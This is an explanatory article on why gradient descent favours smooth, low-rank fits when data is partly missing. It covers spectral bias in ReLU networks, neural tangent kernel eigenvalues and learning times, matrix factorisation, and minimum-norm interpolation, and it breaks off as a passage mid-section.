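# Spectral bias and implicit bias: why gradient descent favours smooth, low-rank fits to partially observed data

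## What does it mean to fill gaps in the data?

Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some exact fits to its data rather than others, when no term in the training objective favours those fits. Spectral bias, or the frequency principle, is the tendency of neural networks to fit the slowly varying part of a target before the rapidly varying part. Researchers began studying both because neural networks often have far more parameters than data points and still predict new data well. Both tendencies are easiest to see where data is missing, because the observations don't directly constrain the predictions there.

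### Two incomplete data sets

A table of film ratings has a row for each viewer and a column for each film, and most of its cells are empty. One such table, from the recommendation service MovieLens, holds 32,000,204 ratings of 87,585 films by 200,948 viewers, according to GroupLens' *ml 32m README*. Roughly 0.18% of its 17.6 billion cells contain a number, even though the publisher left out anyone with fewer than 20 ratings. The table that made the problem of predicting missing ratings famous was fuller, at about 1%. *Matrix Completion from a Few Entries* (2009) recounts that Netflix released some 100 million ratings of 20,000 films by 500,000 customers in 2006 and challenged researchers to predict the rest.

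Filling every empty cell with a 3 produces a table that agrees with every recorded rating, but so does filling the cells with random digits or any other values. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, posed the same problem for a partly answered survey and noted that nobody could solve it without additional information about the table.

An image with missing pixels raises the same difficulty. One common test, included in *Spectral Gating via Damped Oscillations for Adaptive Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), keeps 20% of the pixels and has a network predict the rest. For a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, that leaves 13,107 known values and 52,429 unknown ones, and any choice of the unknown values fits the known ones. Jayasundara and Patel (2026) note in *Implicit Neural Representations* that when any measuring process discards information,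 many distinct signals can explain the same readings.

To compare different ways of filling the gaps, researchers need to know the true values, so they hide values they already have. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) treated matrix completion, the task of predicting the unseen entries of a matrix from the seen ones, as an ordinary prediction problem. Each entry is one data point, the observed entries form the training set, and the average error on the unobserved entries is the test error. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) did the same for images in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, training on a regular grid that holds a quarter of the pixels and measuring the error on the other three quarters.

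A network can fit its training points better while filling the gaps between them worse. Tancik and colleagues trained networks on 32 points of a one-dimensional signal and tested them on the 224 points in between. They passed each position through a set of sine waves before giving it to the network, and varied the strength of the high-frequency waves. As these waves got stronger, the training error fell, but the test error fell only up to an intermediate strength and then rose.

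### Models and training

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds adjustable offsets and applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation. ReLU, a common activation, replaces negative numbers with zero. A coordinate network, also called an implicit neural representation, takes a position, such as a pixel's row and column, and returns the brightness or colour there. Usually one network represents one image, and it can be evaluated at any position, including unobserved ones.

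For a table, the corresponding model is a matrix factorisation. It writes the completed table W as a product of matrices,

$$W = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1,$$

where L is the depth, and training adjusts all the factors. With three or more factors the name is deep matrix factorisation. It amounts to a neural network without activations, which is why theorists use it as a test-bed: the mathematics is within reach, and the training still has much of the character of network training. Arora and colleagues kept every factor at full size, so the product could equal any matrix at all and the model itself ruled out no filling.

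Both models are typically overparameterised, with more adjustable parameters than observations, so many parameter settings fit the data exactly. In one of Arora and colleagues' experiments, training used 2,000 entries of a 100-by-100 table, whereas three full-size factors have 30,000 parameters in total. In the image networks of Tancik and colleagues, each layer had 256 units. The weights between two such layers alone number 65,536, five times the 13,107 known pixels in the example above.

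Training starts from some initial setting of the parameters, usually small random numbers, and computes a loss, here the squared error on the observed entries. The gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a step the opposite way, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - h\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t),$$

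with θ for all the parameters together and h for the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which θ moves along a smooth curve with velocity −∇𝓛(θ). Many proofs concern gradient flow because, as Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains, it is often easier to analyse. The price is that finite steps have effects of their own, which the proofs leave out.

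### Frequency and rank

Two notions of simplicity recur in this subject, smoothness for signals and low rank for tables.

A sum of sine and cosine waves can reproduce any signal sampled at finitely many evenly spaced points (a cosine is a shifted sine). One such signal is the brightness along a row of pixels in an image, with position t running from 0 to 1. The wave sin(2πkt) completes k cycles over the row, and k is its frequency. Gentle shading consists mostly of low frequencies, while edges, hair and print need high ones.

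Suppose we have eight observations, at t = 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 7/8, that match the one-cycle wave sin(2πt). They match the nine-cycle wave sin(2π·9t) equally well, because the two waves coincide at those eight positions. Halfway between observations, the waves have opposite signs. For example, at t = 1/16 the slow wave is at 0.38 and the fast one at −0.38. Infinitely many other curves also fit, since the four-cycle wave sin(8πt) is zero at all eight positions and adding any multiple of it doesn't change the fit. Most people would draw the one-cycle wave, even though the other curves fit the observations equally well.

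Smoothness in this sense is no use for a ratings table, where viewer 17 sits next to viewer 18 by accident. What a table may have is repetition: viewers with similar tastes have similar rows. Let two viewers have rated two films, with one rating missing:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & ? \end{pmatrix}$$

If the missing entry is 1, the lower row is exactly half the upper row, and the whole table is a single pattern, a column of viewer scores multiplied by a row of film scores. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of such patterns, all at right angles to one another. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

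Rank is a blunt count, because a singular value of 0.0001 raises it as much as one of 1,000. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* therefore reports effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007 and which remains in use, for example in *OpticalRec* (2026), a study of recommender systems. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p_r, and take the exponential of the shares' entropy:

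$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_r p_r \ln p_r\Big).$$

When all the non-zero singular values are equal, effective rank equals rank, as *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) notes. Otherwise it is lower. For the small table above:

| Missing entry | Singular values | Rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 5.02 and 0.08 | 2 | 1.08 |
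| 4 | 6 and 2 | 2 | 1.75 |

Low rank is a strong assumption, and it is useful because it leaves far fewer free numbers in the matrix. Candès and Recht counted (2n − r)r of them in an n-by-n matrix of rank r. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 has 975, compared with 10,000 for an unrestricted one, so 2,000 observed entries might be enough to determine the rest. In a ratings table, the assumption is that a few factors account for most of a person's taste. Candès and Recht called that a common belief, and it could be false for a given table.

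### One equation with two unknowns

The simplest example of implicit bias uses a single equation, x + 2y = 5, rather than a neural network. The solutions form a line that contains (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and infinitely many other points. With one observation and two parameters, the problem is overparameterised.

The loss ½(x + 2y − 5)² has gradient (x + 2y − 5) times (1, 2). Only the first factor changes during training, so gradient descent can move only along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with step size 0.1, it moves to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), halving the remaining error at each step, and converges to (1, 2). Because this path meets the solution line x + 2y = 5 at a right angle, (1, 2) is the solution closest to the start, at a distance of √5, or about 2.24.

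The endpoint depends on the starting point. From (4, 0), the same procedure ends at (4.2, 0.4), again the solution nearest to where it began. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that with explicit regularisation, in the form of a small penalty on the squared length of the parameter vector, gradient descent instead ends near the shortest solution from any starting point.

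The argument carries over to any number of linear equations. Each observation contributes a multiple of its own input vector to the gradient, so parameters that start at zero never leave the space spanned by the inputs. With n observations, the search covers at most n dimensions, however many parameters there are (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). That space contains only one exact solution, the shortest one. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) separates this fact, which holds for any algorithm, from the fact that gradient descent stays in the space. From any starting point, gradient flow ends at the exact solution closest to that point.

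The solution closest to the starting point can still be wrong. If the true values were (5, 0), the answer (1, 2) would fit the one observation but give x as 1 instead of 5. Arora and colleagues insist on distinguishing the solution that gradient descent prefers from the correct one, because "implicit regularisation" would explain nothing if it meant only "whatever makes predictions good". One therefore has to describe the preference without looking at the test data.

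Gradient descent does not usefully fill the gaps in a table if each cell is a separate parameter that starts at zero. An empty cell does not enter the loss, so its gradient is zero and its value never changes. Gradient descent therefore reaches the exact fit closest to the starting point, which has zeros in all the gaps. Likewise, an image with one parameter per pixel, all starting at zero, comes out black wherever pixels are unobserved.

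When a matrix is factorised as W = W₂W₁, its entries share parameters. Changing one entry of W₁ alters a whole column of W, and changing one entry of W₂ alters a whole row. A step that improves the fit to one observed rating therefore also changes the predictions in empty cells, even though the loss doesn't depend on them. A coordinate network shares its weights across all positions, and theorists use a function called the neural tangent kernel to track how fitting one position changes the predictions at others.

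Researchers want to know what replaces "closest to the start" in such models. Vardi describes the ideal answer as a function of the parameters that, among all exact fits, is always smallest at the one gradient flow reaches. For linear regression, this function is the distance from the start. For matrix factorisation, an early conjecture was that it is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. According to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), most theory follows this pattern, with some norm or the rank as the quantity to minimise, but rigorous results are mostly limited to simple settings far from everyday practice.

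### What comes first, and what ends up in the gaps

Discussions of implicit bias often conflate which components of the data a model learns first with which function it ends up learning. *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions. Two small problems show that a bias in one can occur without a bias in the other.

The equation x + 2y = 5 has infinitely many solutions to choose from, but only one thing to learn, so there is no order of learning. The equations 3a = 3 and b = 1 have only one solution, a = 1 and b = 1, but gradient flow learns a faster than b. If the loss is again half the squared error and both unknowns start at zero, the error in a shrinks as e^(−9t) and the error in b as e^(−t). At time t = 0.5, a has reached 0.99 and b only 0.39. Stopping then leaves b far from its solution, but with more training the result approaches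 the same answer that any other method of solving the equations would give.

Spectral bias, as defined above, concerns the order in which a network learns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-established result that also concerns order. From suitable starting weights, deep linear networks learn the strongest singular patterns of their task first and the weaker ones later. Other theorems concern the final fit, and many of them assume that training reaches zero error, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions. Real training stops after a finite time, so the order of learning can in effect determine whether the final fit includes a component that the network learns very slowly.

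Suppose the eight brightness values from before mix a one-cycle wave with a three-cycle wave. A network that learns the one-cycle part first will, with enough training, fit the three-cycle part too. Its training error will then be zero, and the order of learning won't affect this final error. We can't tell from the training error or the order of learning how much of the four-cycle wave, which is zero at all eight positions, the network has added between the observations.

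## Why do ReLU networks learn low frequencies first?

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) built a target from known waves so that they could track the order in which a network learns them. They added ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1, with random phases and frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. They sampled the sum at 200 evenly spaced points, which gives the fastest wave four samples per cycle, and trained a ReLU network of 6 layers with 256 units each on all 200 points at every step. During training, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output, which measures how much of each frequency it contains, and divided the strength of each wave by its strength in the target. A ratio near 1 means the network has learned that wave.

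When all ten waves had the same amplitude, the ratios rose in order of frequency, lowest first. In a second run, the amplitudes grew from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The network still learned the low frequencies first, even though the fastest wave contributed 100 times as much to the squared-error loss as the slowest. A procedure that removed the largest errors first would have started with the high frequencies.

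In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) trained a network on only two waves, and it also learned the lower frequency first. It matched the wave of frequency 4 after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) but needed about 22,000 epochs to match the wave of frequency 14 as well.

### Evidence from image classifiers

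A coordinate network takes a position as input, so its frequencies are those of the image it represents. A classifier takes a whole image as input, so its frequency describes how quickly the label it returns changes as the image changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call this the response frequency in *Frequency Principle*. A classifier's output can change rapidly around an image of constant brightness, even though that image has no high frequencies of its own.

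Measuring response frequency directly is infeasible for images, because even the small handwritten digits in MNIST have 784 pixels and would need a Fourier transform over 784 dimensions. Xu and colleagues used two substitutes. First, they projected every image onto the direction in which the images vary most and took a one-dimensional Fourier transform of the labels along it. They did this for a tanh network on MNIST and a small convolutional ReLU network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Second, they averaged each label with the labels of similar images, then treated the averaged labels as the low-frequency part and the remainder as the high-frequency part. They also used this second method on VGG16, a much larger convolutional network. In every case the relative error fell sooner for the low frequencies.

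They also solved the one-dimensional Poisson equation from physics with a network and with Jacobi iteration, an older numerical method that repeatedly recomputes each grid value from its neighbours. The network got the low frequencies right first and Jacobi iteration got the high ones right first, although both were approaching the same solution. The order therefore depends on the procedure as well as the target.

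Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended a test in which Rahaman and colleagues added waves as noise to the labels of MNIST digits. They mixed each CIFAR-10 label with a uniform distribution over the ten classes, and varied the amount of mixing as a sine wave of the image's overall magnitude. The classifiers learned the low-frequency waves almost immediately, but had not learned the highest-frequency ones after 250 epochs.

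Classifiers do not move from low to high frequency everywhere in their input space during training. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues blended one test image gradually into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and measured how fast the classifier's output changed along the way. On CIFAR-10, the output's frequency rose during training along paths between images of different classes and fell along paths within a class. On ImageNet, it also rose between classes, but within classes it fell for some architectures and rose slowly for others. A good classifier has to change its output sharply at the border between cats and dogs and hold it steady among cats, so its frequency need not rise in both places.

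### The spectrum of a function with kinks

Rahaman and colleagues began their explanation with the shape of the functions that ReLU networks compute. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary and a linear function of its inputs on the other, so the whole network computes a continuous function made of linear pieces. With one input, the graph of this function is a line with kinks.

Suppose such a line f runs from t = 0 to t = 1 and ends at the height where it began. Let its slope change by s_j at the kink t_j, counting any change of slope where the end meets the beginning. Integrating by parts twice gives its Fourier coefficient at frequency k:

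$$\int_0^1 f(t)\,e^{-2\pi i k t}\,dt = -\frac{1}{4\pi^2k^2}\sum_j s_j\,e^{-2\pi i k t_j}.$$

Because of the factor 1/k², higher frequencies require larger total slope changes. A sine wave of amplitude 1 has a coefficient of size 1/2, so a kinked line that contains it needs slope changes whose sizes add up to at least 2π²k². The minimum is about 490 for frequency 5 and 49,000 for frequency 50.

Theorem 1 of Rahaman and colleagues generalises this to d inputs. The linear pieces then fill regions with flat walls, and the walls meet in edges and corners. For a non-zero frequency vector **k** of length k, the Fourier transform has the form

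$$\tilde f(\mathbf{k}) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{C_j(\theta,\mathbf{k})\,1_{H_j}(\mathbf{k})}{k^{\,j+1}},$$

where C_j stays bounded as k grows. The indicator 1 with subscript H_j equals one if **k** is perpendicular to some face of dimension d − j, and zero otherwise. Every direction is perpendicular to a corner, which has dimension zero, so in almost all directions only the last term survives and the transform falls as k^−(d+1). In the few directions perpendicular to a wall it falls only as k^−2. For a network that represents an image, with two inputs, doubling the frequency divides the transform by eight in most directions and by four straight across a wall.

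The theorem describes every ReLU network, trained or not, so it does not by itself explain the order of learning. Rahaman and colleagues noted that the numerators cannot exceed the number of linear pieces times the steepest slope, which cannot exceed the product of the layers' weight norms. Gradient descent increases the weights gradually, so large high-frequency components should appear late in training. In their experiment, the weight norms grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. They also showed that a Fourier component's sensitivity to changes in the weights falls with frequency k, at most one power of k more slowly than the component itself.

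These are upper limits on each component, so they don't determine how long training takes to produce it. The theorem holds both for a network that has already learned the wave of frequency 50 and for one that hasn't.

### Smooth activations and small weights

Xu and colleagues traced the low-to-high learning order to the activation function in a network with one input and one hidden layer of tanh units. Tanh is smooth, so its Fourier transform falls off very quickly with frequency. For a unit tanh(wx), the transform's magnitude at angular frequency ω is proportional to 1/sinh(πω/(2|w|)), which shrinks roughly as e^(−πω/(2|w|)).

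This expression depends on the weight w. With w = 0.5, the unit's component at ω = 1 is nearly 290,000 times as strong as its component at ω = 5. Equal errors at the two frequencies contribute to the gradient for the unit's output weight in the same ratio. With w = 5, the ratio is only about 7.

Their theorem makes the small-weight case precise. Take two frequencies that the target contains and that the network hasn't yet fitted, and draw the first-layer weights uniformly from a ball of radius δ around zero. For small enough δ, the probability that the lower frequency has the larger gradient with respect to every single parameter is at least

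$$1 - C e^{-c/\delta},$$

with positive constants C and c. A companion theorem concerns a target made of exactly two frequencies, and establishes that the loss at the lower one falls faster with similarly high probability.

Both theorems describe weights near zero, as they are at the start of training but not at the end. They also rely on the smoothness of tanh. The Fourier transform of a ReLU unit falls as 1/ω² whatever the size of its weight, because multiplying the unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Its component at ω = 1 is therefore always 25 times as strong as at ω = 5. Xu and colleagues cite later work by Luo and colleagues for a proof that covers deeper networks and other activations.

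### The neural tangent kernel

Neither argument gives a learning time. To get one, write u for the list of the network's outputs at the n training inputs and y for the list of targets, and take half the squared distance between them as the loss. Let J be a matrix with one row per training input and one column per parameter, whose entries are the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(u − y), so gradient flow moves the parameters at the rate dθ/dt = −Jᵀ(u − y). The outputs change at J times that rate:

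$$\frac{du}{dt} = -H(u-y), \qquad H = JJ^{\top}.$$

The matrix H is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) evaluated at the training inputs. Its entry H_ij is the dot product of the gradients of outputs i and j, and measures how much a step that corrects output j also moves output i. By the same equation, the output at an unobserved input x changes at the rate −Σ_j H(x, x_j)(u_j − y_j), so the kernel also determines how corrections at the training inputs affect the outputs at unobserved ones.

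H is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Each eigenvector v_i is a pattern of errors over the training points that H merely rescales, by its eigenvalue λ_i. If H stays constant during training, the part of the error along v_i, e_i = v_i · (u − y), obeys an equation of its own:

$$\frac{de_i}{dt} = -\lambda_i e_i, \qquad e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

The equations 3a = 3 and b = 1 from the previous section are the smallest example, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. The error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ_i takes a time of about 3/λ_i to shrink to 5% of its initial size. Larger steps don't allow the slow patterns to be learned as quickly as the fast ones, because gradient descent diverges once the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

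What remains is to find out which patterns have large eigenvalues. Basri and colleagues calculated them for a ReLU network with one very wide hidden layer, training only the first layer of weights, on inputs spread evenly around a circle. Averaged over random starting weights, and with an adjustable offset in each unit, the kernel is

$$H_{ij} = \frac{1}{4\pi}\,(x_i\cdot x_j + 1)\,\big(\pi - \arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)\big).$$

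The kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so each row of the kernel matrix is a shifted copy of the row above. The matrix's eigenvectors are therefore sine and cosine waves. Each frequency k, counted in cycles around the circle, has its own learning speed, set by its eigenvalue, which is close to 1/(π²k²) for large k.

With λ proportional to 1/k², frequencies 1, 5 and 10 need times in the ratio 1 : 25 : 100. The exact eigenvalues give a steeper start, because the one-cycle wave has an eigenvalue well above what the 1/k² rule assigns to it:

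| Frequency k | Exact eigenvalue | Time by the 1/k² rule | Time from the exact eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2263 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.00405 | 25 | 56 |
| 10 | 0.00104 | 100 | 217 |

The power of k comes from the same Fourier decay that Rahaman and colleagues studied, applied to the gradients instead of the network's output. The derivative of a ReLU unit with respect to one of its input weights jumps where the unit switches on, so its Fourier components fall as 1/k. The kernel multiplies two such gradients, which gives 1/k². The derivative with respect to an output weight is the unit's output, which has a kink but no jump, so its components fall as 1/k² and its contribution to the kernel falls as 1/k⁴. When gradient descent trains both layers, the input weights therefore contribute most of the kernel at high frequencies.

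Basri and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on one pure frequency k at a time and counting the epochs until the error dropped to 5% of its initial value. On the circle, with 1,001 training points, they estimated that this time grew as k^1.94 for both a shallow network with 4,000 hidden units and a network with five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a ten-layer residual network, in which some connections skip layers. For inputs on an ordinary sphere, the theory gives k³, and the measured exponents were between 2.74 and 3.13.

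The agreement is closer than the theory justifies. The theorem behind the calculation requires the number of hidden units to grow as the seventh power of the number of data points. For 1,001 points, that power is about 10²¹, before the theorem's other factors. Basri and colleagues also trained all the layers of the deeper networks, although the theory covers training only one layer. However, the networks were small and their inputs had very simple shapes, and Basri and colleagues left open how far such results apply to large practical systems.

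### Why odd frequencies need an offset

Earlier versions of the kernel calculation left out each unit's adjustable offset, usually called the bias term (unrelated to spectral bias). Basri and colleagues showed that without these offsets, a two-layer ReLU network cannot represent any odd frequency from 3 upwards on the circle.

A short identity explains the result:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12 |z|.$$

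A ReLU unit without an offset outputs (z + |z|)/2, where z = w · x. As x goes once around the circle, z traces a single one-cycle wave. The absolute value |z| is the same at x and at the opposite point −x. A wave with k cycles has the same value at opposite points if k is even and changes sign if k is odd, so |z| contains only even frequencies. The unit therefore contains only frequency 1 and even frequencies, and a sum of such units has no others. With an offset b, the unit depends on |w · x + b|, which differs between opposite points, so the higher odd frequencies appear too.

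In the kernel without offsets, the odd frequencies from 3 up have eigenvalue zero, so training never reduces the error at those frequencies. On a finite set of points this failure is harder to see, because the network can still fit them all. Basri and colleagues sampled the wave cos(3θ) at 51 points and fitted a network with 2,000 hidden units and no offsets, adjusting only its output weights. The network could not produce cos(3θ), so it passed through every point using only even frequencies and swung wildly in between.

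### Beyond the circle

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version for inputs from any distribution on a sphere, training both layers. Take the eigenfunctions of the kernel with the largest eigenvalues, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue among them. Let E(T) be the size of the error in those directions after T steps, and E₀ the size of the targets in the same directions. With enough data and enough hidden units, with high probability,

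$$E(T) \le 2(1-\lambda)^T E_0 + \epsilon.$$

Unlike earlier results, this theorem doesn't require a network wide enough to fit all the data. A narrower network still learns the components with large eigenvalues, while those with smaller eigenvalues need more units, more examples and more time. The theorem also makes no assumption about the labels.

For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, which generalise the sine and cosine waves on a circle. Their degree k corresponds to frequency. Cao and colleagues showed that for even k the eigenvalue falls no faster than about k^−(d+1) when k is much larger than d. This matches the exponents of 2 on the circle and 3 on the ordinary sphere. When d is much larger than k, the corresponding bound is d^−(k−1), so in high dimensions each further degree can shrink the eigenvalue by a factor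 of about d. Their network had no offsets, so the odd degrees from 3 up again have eigenvalue zero.

They tested the order on a network with 4,096 hidden units, using 1,000 training points in ten dimensions and a target made of harmonics of degree 1, 2 and 4. The network learned degree 1 first, then 2, then 4, even when the higher degrees had larger amplitudes. The order stayed the same when they drew the inputs non-uniformly, although the harmonics are then no longer the exact eigenfunctions.

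Such a result is less useful in high dimensions, because a network needs at least as many examples as there are harmonics to learn all harmonics up to a given degree. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions there are 4,720,127 independent harmonics of degree 2 alone, but the training set has only 50,000 images. There are therefore far more low-frequency functions than the data can tell apart, and for evenly spread inputs of that dimension, the theorem guarantees only that the network learns the simplest components.

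Depth and width change spectral bias less than one might expect as long as the kernel stays fixed. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that deeper fully connected networks have kernels with the same spectral properties as shallower ones, which suggests that depth alone doesn't improve generalisation in this setting. According to *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026), widening a network shifts the eigenvalues but doesn't change how fast they decay with frequency. But Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that wider classifiers picked up label noise of a given frequency more readily. These two findings can both hold if a wider network learns every frequency faster while the ratios between the learning times stay the same.

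### Changing the activation

If the learning speeds come from the gradients of individual units, changing the activation should change those speeds. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, tested this with a triangular activation they call Hat. It is zero for negative inputs, rises to 1 at input 1, falls back to zero at input 2 and is zero for all larger inputs.

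In their theory, they place m units at equal intervals along a line and train only the output weights. With ReLU units, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalue grows as m⁴, so for 100 units it is on the order of 10⁸. With Hat units whose width matches their spacing, the ratio stays bounded however many units there are, so all components of the error shrink at roughly the same speed. This is because a Hat unit is a narrow triangle, whose Fourier components are nearly equal up to a frequency of about one over its width. The units therefore have no strong bias towards low frequencies within the range they can represent.

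This result also weakens the argument from Fourier decay. A Hat unit is the sum of three ReLU units,

$$\mathrm{Hat}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2),$$

so a Hat network also computes a continuous function made of linear pieces, and Rahaman and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to it unchanged. If the decay of the function's spectrum were enough to produce the order of learning, Hat networks would have it too. The parameterisation matters, meaning which functions a small change in the weights adds.

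Hong and colleagues then repeated the ten-wave experiment, training with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each parameter. After 80,000 epochs the ReLU network still had a training loss of about 10⁻³. A Hat network of the same size reached 10⁻²² in 800 epochs, with all frequencies converging quickly. The two networks also had different starting weights and learning rates, so the activation may not explain the whole gap. The training loss covers only 200 points and doesn't measure how well the network fits the curve between those points.

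Smooth activations seem to favour smoother fits than ReLU does. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, used networks to reconstruct functions from theoretical physics, given constraints that infinitely many functions satisfy. Networks with tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, came within a few percent of the known answers, while ReLU networks gave less smooth and less accurate results. Sine activations have a frequency setting that gives the user some control over how smooth the fit is.

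### When the kernel changes during training

All these learning times assume a constant H, but in general H depends on the parameters, which change during training. The assumption holds as the width goes to infinity with suitably scaled starting weights, because the kernel then converges to a fixed function and the distance the parameters travel shrinks to zero (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026, *First Learn, Then Memorize*). Training is in the kernel regime, or lazy training, when the kernel hardly changes, and in the feature-learning regime, or rich regime, when it changes substantially.

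In the kernel regime, the hidden layers stay close to their random initialization, and the network combines a fixed set of random features. In the feature-learning regime, the hidden units adapt to the data, and the equation for the error is no longer linear. Some of the supposed limits of the kernel regime are disputed. Earlier work concluded that in infinitely wide networks, the kernel's prediction stops depending on the data as depth grows. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) showed that infinitely wide ReLU networks avoid this if depth and stopping time are scaled together.

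Networks of ordinary size leave the kernel regime. *How Learnable Grids Recover Fine Detail in Low Dimensions* (2025) tests this on coordinate networks with layers of 512 units, a width that its theory section treats as large enough for a stable kernel. At the start of training, the kernel's eigenvalues were low and nearly the same for every encoding of the input positions. After 300 epochs, they had risen and differed between encodings. The kernel stayed roughly constant through the second half of training. The exponential formula still applies to a short stretch of training if it uses the kernel of that moment, but a forecast based on the starting weights is wrong in the early phase, when the network learns the low frequencies.

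The eigenvectors can be the bigger problem. When inputs are evenly spread on a circle, the eigenvectors are sine waves by symmetry, and only then does a small eigenvalue mean a high frequency. In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) examined networks that map one function to another, in this case to the solution of the Poisson equation. They trained five models with Adam and computed the kernel at the end of training, including Adam's rescaling of the steps, because the kernel at the start did not determine the final error.

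In nearly every model that failed to learn the solution fully, the remaining error lay mostly along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, as kernel theory predicts. But in the two dense networks, one with GELU activations and one with none, these eigenvectors looked like random mixtures of sine waves of all frequencies. Beyond the lowest frequencies, the remaining error was the same size at every frequency, and in the GELU network it shrank at the same rate across frequencies.

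The usual plot of relative error would still have shown a spectral bias. True solutions of the Poisson equation contain little at high frequencies, so an error of constant size becomes very large relative to them. With smooth inputs, the relative error grew as the fourth power of the frequency, even though the network learned all frequencies at the same speed. Fourier neural operators, which process each frequency with separate weights, were closer to the textbook account. In the linear version with smooth inputs, the network learned each sine wave at its own speed.

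Some of the delay that Xu and colleagues saw at high frequencies in their image tests could come from how they measured error. They divided each error by the size of the same component in the labels, and the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 are mostly low-frequency. Rahaman and colleagues' ten-wave experiment avoids this problem because its high frequencies were at least as strong as its low ones. Basri and colleagues' convergence times avoid it too, because they trained on one frequency at a time. The order of learning is well established for ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs. Ainslie and colleagues studied neither ReLU activations nor coordinate networks, so their result does not contradict the measurements on the circle, but it is a reason to check the eigenvectors in other settings.

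Which patterns a network learns first also depends on how the inputs are arranged. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) analyses very deep networks, assuming that training changes the correlations between inputs only slightly. The kernel's eigenvectors then line up with the principal modes of the data set, the directions in which the inputs vary most. For evenly spread positions, those modes are low-frequency waves, so the preference for low frequencies is a special case. Rahaman and colleagues had already found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a more convoluted surface inside a larger space.

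For networks that learn features, no comparable calculation predicts the eigenvectors in advance. The kernel could in principle drift in any direction as the weights change, but in practice it moves systematically. According to *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026), the mechanism that drives it toward some configurations rather than others is largely unknown.

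## What does a fully trained network predict in the gaps?

Spectral bias affects how long a network takes to fit each frequency, but a network trained to zero error fits every frequency present in the observations. Its predictions between the observations depend on which of the many exact fits training reaches. In the kernel regime, we can calculate that fit.

### The exact fit with the smallest norm

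If H stays constant and the output starts at zero everywhere, adding up the changes in the output at an unobserved input x over the whole of training gives

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,H(x, x_j),$$

where a_j is the total correction from observation j. The fit has to equal y_i at every training input, which gives n equations for the n numbers a_j, with the solution a = H⁻¹y. The time that each pattern took to learn has dropped out.

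The same function has a second description, which makes the preference easier to see. Write φ_k for the kernel's eigenfunctions, such as the sine and cosine waves on a circle, and λ_k for their eigenvalues. A function f = Σ c_k φ_k has the squared norm

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{c_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Training ends at the minimum-norm interpolant, the function with the smallest norm among all those that pass through the observations. Similarly, in the x + 2y = 5 example, gradient descent went to the solution nearest its starting point. In the kernel regime, the output depends linearly on the parameters, and adding c_k φ_k to the output requires moving the parameters a distance of c_k/√λ_k. For the same c_k, components with smaller eigenvalues therefore require larger parameter changes.

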